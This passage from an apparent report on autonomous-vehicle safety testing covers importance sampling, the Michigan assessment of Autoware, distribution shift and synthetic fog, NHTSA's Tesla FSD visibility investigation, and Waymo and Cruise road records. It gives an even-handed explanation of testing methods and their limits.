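Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks with simulated traffic around it. The estimates needed 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Plain testing would need more than 20 million runs on each to reach the same precision. Nobody could check these results against 20 million natural runs on a track. With so few runs, a kind of crash that the sampler rarely produces would probably not appear, and the confidence interval would not account for it.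 The method varied only the vehicles and the shape of the road, so the estimates did not cover factors such as weather or broken traffic lights.

### The Behavioral Safety Assessment of October 2026

A group based at the University of Michigan has built an outside test of driverless cars around this method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and give the results in *Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, using one method to search for failures and another to estimate how often they occur.

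The *Behavioral Competency Test* checks for failures in 14 standard situations, such as a left turn across traffic. The testers chose 33 to 99 cases for each situation, with more cases where avoiding a crash takes harder braking. They ran each case three times, and a collision in any run meant failing that situation.

Autoware.Universe passed six situations and failed eight. It didn't hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk in any of 150 runs, but it hit a pedestrian crossing elsewhere in 78 of 99 runs. On left turns across traffic, it crashed in only seven of 273 runs, so it could easily have passed a smaller test. It tended to be too cautious in the situations it passed, and when vehicles cut in, it overreacted about four times out of five.

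The group certifies a passed situation at 95% confidence, but unlike the usual statistical confidence, this figure depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in test, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure among those similar cases to zero. The seven scattered crashes on left turns are a reason to doubt this kind of assumption.

The *Driving Intelligence Test* estimates the crash rate in continuous traffic. The driving software completed about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has signalled intersections and three roundabouts. The estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, so the software crashed about 1,000 times as often.

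That gap is too large for small errors in the traffic model to explain. But a system this unsafe hardly needs importance sampling, because plain simulation would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles, enough for a rough estimate. A car close to the human rate would be a harder test of the method, because undersampling any one kind of crash could change whether the car passes.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. When another car edged into a roundabout at one particular position, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a vehicle facing a red light, because the software's predictions did not account for traffic signals. Neither fault necessarily causes a collision, so a search that rewarded only crashes might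 have missed them.

The researchers tested only the planner, so the crash rate excludes crashes that would happen because the sensors missed something. They also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child. Using its own sensors, the Tesla passed all ten cases. The researchers presented this track test only as a demonstration. A car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

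Liu, Yan and colleagues had already reported this crash rate and Tesla version in May 2025, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Its summary gave six passes out of 14, but its main text gave eight. The 2026 version gives six throughout.

### Implausible traffic

Critics object that adversarial searches find crashes that real traffic would never produce. Feng's team generated one crash in which three vehicles boxed in the tested car and caused a collision. Each movement was physically possible, but three real drivers would be unlikely to make them together. Designing the car to defend itself against such attacks could also make it brake too readily in ordinary traffic.

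*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a search rewarded only for bad outcomes can exploit faults in the simulator or keep producing the same narrow family of crashes. Two collisions can also earn the same reward even though one car may have noticed the other vehicle too late while the other may have seen it but steered badly. Engineers therefore can't tell from a count of collisions which fault to repair.

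Importance sampling partly answers the objection, since an absurd scenario gets a tiny weight and barely affects the estimated rate. A program that only looks for failures has no such correction and needs a limit on the traffic it generates. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, add a penalty for departing from a model of realistic traffic. Their program minimises

cost of the scenario + *λ* × *KL*

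where the first term is low for dangerous scenarios and *λ* sets the price of being unrealistic. *KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*p*ₐ/*p*₀) over the generated scenarios. Here *p*ₐ is a scenario's probability under the adversarial program and *p*₀ its probability under the realistic model. A scenario that the program generates ten times too often contributes log 10, or 2.3.

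The method also lets the program control only a few vehicles, and uses a small language model to reject candidates, such as parked cars, that couldn't plausibly interfere. In the reported tests, it improved collision discovery by 9.01% over the best competing method on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and by up to 21.43% on nuPlan, another such collection.

So a search can become more realistic without finding fewer failures. But the penalty limits only the average departure from realistic traffic, so an individual scenario can still be absurd. Choosing *λ* also takes judgement. If it is too high, the program may stop generating rare behaviour that does happen, such as a driver going the wrong way around a roundabout.

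### When the traffic model is wrong

Both the penalty and the weights are correct only if the traffic model is accurate. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model predicts, crashes from cut-ins get one tenth of the weight they should have. Running more simulations won't correct this. Small errors can also multiply. If a crash depends on ten actions in a row and the model underestimates the probability of each by 20%, the crash gets only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its proper weight.

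Liu and colleagues checked their model against crash records. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was similar. To produce these crashes, the researchers made simulated drivers occasionally ignore a nearby vehicle, then adjusted how often each kind of error occurred until the crash types matched the records. A match reached this way is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. The researchers had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation. Crash records for human drivers also can't show how people behave around a driverless car. People may cut in more often if they expect the car to give way.

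The sampler also relies on a model of a typical human driver. Because the testers treat the driverless car as a black box, the sampler identifies dangerous actions by estimating whether a human driver would crash. If a human would cope easily but the car would not, the sampler leaves the traffic unchanged. Failures specific to the software then occur only as often as they would in ordinary traffic, so a few thousand runs will probably miss the rare ones.

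A wrong model of sensor errors can cause a similar problem. The truck study treated its assumed errors as an upper limit, on the grounds that a sensor meeting the specification would do no worse. This limits the size of each error but not how long it lasts. Suppose the simulator draws a new, independent error ten times a second. The chance that the error stays more than one standard deviation to the left for three seconds is 0.16³⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. If a real sensor's error tends to stay the same for three seconds, the chance is close to 16%. The simulation would then treat a common failure as practically impossible.

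Testers can measure how much their estimated crash rate depends on assumptions about traffic. They can keep the same simulated crashes and recalculate the weights under a different traffic model, for example one in which drivers cut in twice as often. If the new estimate falls on the other side of the pass mark, they need better traffic data before they can rely on the rate. This check doesn't cover behaviour that the sampler never produced. Engineers can still learn from the crashes under either model, as long as the events that led to them could happen on a road.

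## Testing under conditions the training data did not cover

Testers can recalculate a crash rate for different traffic only if their simulation produced that traffic at least a few times. The same limit applies to changes in weather, city or camera. How to test for distribution shift depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Driverless taxi | Police face recognition |
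|---|---|---|
| The mix of known conditions | A service that engineers tested mostly in dry months runs through a wet winter | A force that mainly searched with daytime pictures takes on more night-time robberies |
| How things look | A new city has different road markings and ambulances | New cameras compress their pictures more heavily |
| How people behave | Drivers learn that the taxi always gives way and start cutting in front of it | Shoplifters learn where the cameras are and keep their heads down |
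| Something wholly new | A street is under water, and no training recording shows one | A witness has sharpened the probe image with an AI program that invented parts of the face |

The overall failure rate is the sum of *pᵢ × fᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of driving done in condition *i* and *fᵢ* is the failure rate in that condition. A wet winter changes only the shares. New road markings or bolder drivers change the failure rates, even if the tester's list of conditions stays the same. A flooded street adds a new condition to the sum, one that nobody has measured.

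Conditions often change in several ways at once. A driverless car moved from Boston to Singapore must handle unfamiliar buildings and signs, as well as traffic that drives on the left. Changes in people's behaviour are especially hard to test for before release because the release may cause them.

### When only the mix changes

Suppose, using invented rates, that the software makes an error in 1% of dry scenes and 10% of scenes in heavy rain. In a city where 5% of scenes have heavy rain and the rest are dry, the average error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. In a city where 30% have heavy rain, the same software has an average error rate of 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.7%, more than twice as high.

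A tester who recorded separate failure rates for rain and dry weather can predict the overall rate in the second city from its weather records alone. As in importance sampling, each rain test from the first city counts six times (30% rain in the second city divided by 5% in the first), and each dry test counts about 0.74 times (70/95).

The accuracy of the prediction depends on the rain data. If the tester ran 1,000 scenes, 50 of them in heavy rain, and the software failed in five of those 50, the true failure rate in heavy rain could be from about 3% to 22%. Even if the dry rate is exactly 1%, the average failure rate in the wet city could then be from 1.7% to 7.2%. Reweighting also assumes that "heavy rain" means the same in both cities, although one may have better drains or brighter street lamps.

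Suppose a third city has 60% dry scenes, 30% heavy rain and 10% snow, and the tester has no data from snow. The average failure rate is 0.6% + 3.0% + 0.1 × *f*, where *f* is the unknown failure rate in snow. It could be anywhere from 3.6% to 13.6%. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because the weight for snow would be 0.10 divided by zero. A program that drops snow and rescales the other two conditions would report 4.0%. A tester who accepts that figure assumes, without test evidence, that snow is no harder than the average of dry and wet weather.

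### What a statistical guarantee assumes

The rule of three assumes that each test is a random draw from the conditions of use. If 600 face searches with sharp photographs return no false match, the 0.5% upper limit on the false-match rate applies only to searches with sharp photographs.

*Conformal prediction*, a popular way to attach a guarantee to a learned model, makes a similar assumption. Suppose the software estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and engineers measure its error in 19 test scenes. If the next scene comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 95% chance of not being the largest. Engineers can therefore use the largest of the 19 errors as a safety margin without knowing how the model works. But if the 19 scenes were clear and the next is foggy, its error may exceed all of them, and engineers can't tell from the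 calculation that the guarantee no longer holds.

Even when test conditions match those in use, the guarantee holds only on average across scenes. If 5% of scenes are foggy, a margin that holds in every clear scene and fails in every foggy one still meets the 95% target.

Statisticians can extend a guarantee to changed conditions, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. The failure rate in use can't exceed the test rate plus the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions. This distance is 0.25 between the cities with 5% and 30% rain, so the bound is 1.45% + 25%, or about 26%, when the actual rate is 3.7%. A bound this loose is of little use for approving a release, and in practice the tester would also have to estimate the distance.

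### Holding out a whole city

To measure how a new city affects a system's performance, testers leave all recordings from that city out of training and then test the system on them. A random split doesn't do this, because it puts pictures of the same street into both the training and test sets. WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, helped make such tests standard in machine learning. Its test data come from hospitals, wildlife cameras or countries that the training data leave out. Testers can hold out a camera model or a season in the same way.

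Driving researchers have been slower to adopt the practice. The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, according to *SV-WAM* (2026). The standard protocol trains and tests software on both cities, and *CityGen* (2026) points out that this does not explicitly assess how well the software copes with a new city. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) argues that geographic overlap between training and test data inflates the scores of driving software.

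*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports how a planner called SparseDrive, trained only on data from Boston, performed when tested on three Singapore districts. Path error is the distance between the planned position and the position the human driver reached. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that run into a labelled road user.

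| | Path error | Collision rate | Path error after adaptation | Collision rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

Path error rose by at least 70% in every district. The collision rate rose 51-fold in Holland Village, but that ratio is fragile because 0.01% of all the labelled moments in nuScenes, about 40,000 at two a second, is only four. Queenstown and One-North had almost the same path error but very different collision rates, so a tester needs both measures. Both are open-loop measures.

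The software may do worse in Singapore than in Boston because Singapore is unfamiliar or because it is harder to drive in, and comparing results from the two cities can't show which. *CityGen* sets up a benchmark that can separate these explanations. One version of the software trains only on Singapore, another trains on both cities, and both are tested in Boston. The difference in their results shows how much worse the software does without training data from Boston.

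The adaptation in the last two columns changes the software while it runs, using the new pictures it receives. It closed between 8% and 46% of the gap to Boston. It also complicates testing, because software that keeps adjusting itself on the road is not exactly the version that passed the tests.

Results from different studies are hard to compare. *RoCA* (2025) also moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore and reports a path error of 0.544 metres, lower than the other study found even in Boston. The two studies may have trained or scored the planner differently. Such differences can evidently affect the error as much as the change of city, so a pass mark for path error has to specify the scoring method.

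There is also evidence that driving software can transfer well to new data. *GeoWAM* (2026) reports nuScenes results for a planner that learned to plan only from NAVSIM, another collection of recorded drives. The planner had a path error of 1.28 metres and a collision rate of 0.24%. After extra training on the 3D geometry of driving scenes, these fell to 0.89 metres and 0.12%, better than the results of planners tuned on nuScenes itself. But the two collections may share cities, so the planner may not have been tested in a new place.

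Small adjustments can also leak data from a held-out test. Software usually rescales speed and acceleration by their typical values, and a tester who calculates those values from the new city has already used its data. *SV-WAM* avoided this by keeping the NAVSIM values when testing on nuScenes.

Recorded drives show little about how local drivers would react to the car. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports on driving policies transferred from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. Policies that adapted to the new city without any recordings of local drivers substantially outperformed those that did not adapt. The paper warns against comparing its realism scores between cities, because the scores depend on the city.

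### Adding fog, blur and sensor faults

Testers can't hold out data from a condition they never recorded, but they can add an artificial version of it to ordinary pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich established this method in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions, including motion blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, to labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so the tester can measure how quickly errors grow as severity increases. The tester can also compare each foggy picture with its clear original, so any difference in the result comes from the fog.

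The standard formula for fog makes distant objects fade more than near ones:

brightness in fog = *J* × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*βd*)

*J* is the object's brightness in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object and *β* sets the fog's density. Engineers often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/*β*. With a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 55% of her contrast, and one 25 metres away keeps 22%. A program that adds fog to an image therefore needs the distance to everything in it. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimate these distances from a single camera image and add matching fog to the lidar data.

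Sensor faults are easier to imitate. Testers can freeze one camera, blank out part of a lens or delay the lidar data by a fifth of a second.

Many researchers report results for the worst corruption or group instead of the average, as testers of face recognition do with demographic groups. But the worst of many small groups looks bad partly by chance. If software fails 5% of the time in each of 20 groups, and each group has 100 tests, the worst group will show nine or more failures about three times in four. A tester should retest the worst group on fresh data before blaming the condition.

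### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

The most direct evidence comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes pictures with synthetic corruptions of medium severity, then on ACDC, a collection of real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores rose and fell together:

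| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall is reasonable for comparing models, but their claim that researchers need not go out to photograph bad weather goes too far. Based on the squared correlations, scores in synthetic fog account for 12% of the variation in scores in real fog, and the share for night is 7%. A developer who chose the model with the best score in synthetic fog would often choose wrongly for real fog.

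Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, even though it is a picture of ice crystals laid over the scene. Perhaps the synthetic scores mainly measure how robust a model is in general, rather than how it handles a particular kind of weather. A correlation also doesn't measure how much performance drops. It could be perfect even if every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow.

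Making the synthetic pictures more realistic may help. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected measurements fall within the range of real photographs. According to the paper, this checks appearance but not whether the models that cope best with synthetic weather also cope best with real weather. Only eight of its 253 pairs of image corruptions had a correlation of 0.80 or more, so testers can't drop many corruptions as duplicates.

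*FogDrive* (2026) simulates driving in three densities of fog, and it also advises checking any result against real measurements. Its fog affects cameras and lidar but not radar. A car's radar data would therefore be perfect in every test, so the test couldn't show how well the radar works in bad weather.

Developers also use synthetic fog for training. Mohamed and Huang found that models trained on a mixture of fog densities did about as well as those trained on a single density and used 25% less data. But if the same program generates the fog for both training and testing, the software may learn patterns specific to that program and score well without performing any better in real fog. The final test should use real fog, or at least fog from a different program.

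### Noticing unfamiliar input

No list of tests can include every new condition, so engineers add a monitor that should detect input unlike the training data. A simple monitor converts each image into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the lists for the training images, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. A supervised car can then warn its driver, while a driverless car has to slow down or pull over. Face search software can refuse the image, which matters because police often have only a poor-quality image to search with.

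An unusual scene can be harmless, like a giant inflatable gorilla outside a car dealer, while ordinary glare at sunset can hide a stopped truck. Testers should therefore use conditions that the monitor's developers haven't seen, and check whether the monitor raises the alarm before the driving software fails.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose a car meets dense fog in one minute out of 1,000, and the monitor detects fog in 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 minutes it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. Drivers will soon ignore it. If the developer raises the alarm threshold, the monitor will miss more fog.

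An alarm is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to stop. At 70 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 117 metres to stop. The alarm therefore has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver has looked away. The fallback also needs its own test, because a car that stops in a fast lane in fog may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

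### Tesla's software in fog, dust and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation that began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*,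 2026).

Tesla started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) could almost serve as a test plan for a monitor of this kind. It asks Tesla for:

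- the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time from the first obscured view to the system's recognition of it, and from there to the alert;
- the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training and test data;
- counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, with the thresholds that Tesla used;
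- any visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the system miss more hazards. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A benchmark that counted alerts would score the old and new versions the same, even if drivers noticed the new one less.

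Tesla's public claims make FSD's operating limits hard to determine. NHTSA asks the company to justify statements including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

The investigation has not established a defect, and a failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes alone. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a complete answer wouldn't show how often the system fails per mile in those conditions.

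Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the company's tests and the details of each crash. The case was apparently still open in mid-October, since Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the case.

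NHTSA has not published figures on how much fog, dust and glare Tesla's training data contained. If the data contained little, Tesla could collect more recordings of those conditions. But if the software lost sight of the vehicle ahead despite plenty of such recordings, more may not help, and the cars may need another kind of sensor.

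## Road trials and what the road record shows

After simulation and track tests, companies take their cars onto public roads and hand control to the software in stages.

### The stages of a road trial

| Stage | Who drives | What testers learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving | The software, with a safety driver ready to take over | How the car copes with real streets and traffic | What would have happened if the safety driver had not stepped in |
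| Running unseen (*shadow mode*) | A person, while the software plans each move but controls nothing | Where the software's plan differs from the driver's | How other road users would have reacted to that plan |
| Staff-only rides | The software, with employees as passengers | Whether pick-ups, doors and remote help work with nobody at the wheel | How strangers use the car |
| Driverless public rides within narrow limits | The software | How the complete service performs | Faults too rare for a small fleet to meet |
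| Expansion | The software | How the car handles more miles and places | Faults that appear only in the next city or season |

Shadow mode can be used before supervised driving begins. It is also useful after launch, because a new version can run in the background on cars that the old version is driving.

The supervised stage depends on a safety driver who has little to do for hours and then has to react within a second or two. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

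Companies have no common threshold for moving from one stage to the next. A careful company decides beforehand how often the car must have encountered the conditions of the next stage, and which faults would stop the move. It also checks that remote staff and local emergency services are ready. An internal safety board then approves the step, and a regulator may have to issue a permit.

Supervised miles alone aren't enough to decide whether a driverless vehicle is ready for release, because human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash with a serious injury only about once in five million miles. The decision has to be based mainly on near misses, takeovers and simulation.

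Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). A fault that causes trouble once in a million miles would have had a 7% chance of showing up in 2020, but would have shown up about 21 times in 2024.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving, whether the software gives up control or the safety driver takes it. California has long required companies that test with safety drivers to report disengagements, but ranking companies by miles per disengagement can be misleading.

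Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. Safety drivers at the first take over 100 times, and those at the second take over 20 times. Engineers then simulate what each car would have done without the takeover and find two collisions for the first company and five for the second. The raw count makes the second company look five times better, although its software would have crashed more often. (The numbers are invented.)

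The number of safety-driver takeovers depends on the route, since 100,000 miles of empty suburban road produce fewer than the same distance downtown. It also depends on how nervous the drivers are. A company can lower the count by telling them to wait longer before stepping in, but this makes the trial more dangerous. The count also misses some failures, because a car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus may be past it before the safety driver intervenes.

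Disengagements are still useful to engineers who examine them one by one, but crashes are a better measure for comparing a driverless service with human drivers.

### The newest comparison with human drivers

The newest figures are Waymo's own and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are per million miles and include every crash of the given kind involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

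| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbags because these are reported fairly reliably for both human and automated drivers. Tow-aways would be a poor choice because operators send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all driverless operators and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did.

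The reduction was larger at intersections than in front-to-rear crashes. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Many of those 88 were probably beyond the car's control. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, driverless cars ran into someone else only about 12 times for every 100 times someone ran into them.

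Three adjustments affect these results.

City streets have more crashes than suburban ones, and a taxi spends more time on them than the average car does. Waymo therefore weights each area's human crash rate by the share of its own miles driven there. If Waymo drove half its miles in a district with six injury crashes per million miles and half in a district with two, the benchmark would be four, even if most residents drove mainly in the quieter district.

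*Unreported crashes.* Driverless-car companies have to report minor contacts that many human drivers would not. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. It makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

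The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the human benchmark is exact. Estimates for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet with the same serious-crash rate would have had none about 15% of the time.

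### Objections and replies

Waymo wrote the comparison, chose the benchmark and has an interest in the result. It says that the crash reports are public, and it lists the ones it counted so that others can repeat the comparison.

Teoh and colleagues did an independent check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read 736 reports of crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

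The two studies differ most in San Francisco. For injury crashes there, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS finds 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because IIHS used the whole urbanised area, including the suburbs. Using that area makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo, but IIHS still found 76% fewer injury crashes, compared with Waymo's figure of 90%. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, the reduction in San Francisco was only 35%.

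IIHS still relied on the companies for some of its data. Waymo supplied the mileage, which no federal rule requires it to publish, and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read such descriptions and identify which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that it was the automated car, but the model identified that car in only seven of them, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but they were reading the same kind of text.

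Insurance claims are an alternative to police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

Deaths are much harder to judge. IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would be expected to have about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo has since driven roughly the distance that the rule of three requires at the national death rate, but its software changed many times over those miles, and its main table combines deaths with serious injuries. The large fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but it is not a direct measurement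 of that rate.

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the bar set by the average human driver "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe, but they defend that benchmark as a measure of how people actually drive. Against a stricter baseline of drivers in the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, the insurance analysis still found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

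Driverless cars have lower injury rates partly because many of them are empty when they crash. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Jang compared the more serious crashes of both kinds of car and found an injury in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human-driven ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

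The results also apply only where the cars have driven. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance. IIHS warns against applying its result to new cities or other companies. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample but published too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

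### Cruise: what happened after the collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it would after a minor collision in a traffic lane, and dragged her about 20 feet.

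Cruise ended driverless operation that month and recalled 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a crash. The first collision may have been unavoidable, but the dragging happened because the software moved the car again after it had stopped.

More road testing was unlikely to reveal this fault. Cruise estimated in its recall that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. The chance of such a crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%.

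Hazard analysis could have caught this failure, because pulling over after a collision is a specified function and an engineer can ask what happens if someone is under the car. Simulation could also have caught it, but only if the run continued after the impact. Most collision tests stop at impact because they are scored on whether the car hit anyone and how hard. On a track, testers could push a soft mannequin under the bumper and check whether the car stays still.

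Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted filing a false report. The crash comparisons depend on the same reporting system.

### The San Francisco power cut: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo cars stalled at the dark junctions and blocked streets. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026) reports a 40-minute delay to one emergency vehicle, but it is a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics and is weak evidence for the details. Waymo shut down the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

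Waymo said its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and that its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a remote assistant a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per question. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars normally ask ten a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 35, the queue grows by 15 cars a minute, and after ten minutes a car that joins it has to wait seven and a half minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

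A single car would have passed a track test with a dead traffic light, and 20 cars would have passed a supervised trial. The fault appears only when the fleet is large and the cars all need help for the same reason. A stress test of the whole service, with hundreds of simulated cars sending questions to the real remote staff, could have found it. Emergency planners run similar exercises, and a city-wide power cut is an obvious case to include.

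Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, but delays caused by a stalled car that nobody hits rarely appear in those reports, so the safety statistics almost entirely omit them. The Verge Today (2026) makes this point about a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

### Flooded roads: the car saw the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down at a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, then drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* reports that the fault could make them enter standing water on faster roads.

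The same day, Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and changed their maps, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. This stopgap kept the cars away from the danger, but Waymo was still working on the full repair when it filed the recall.

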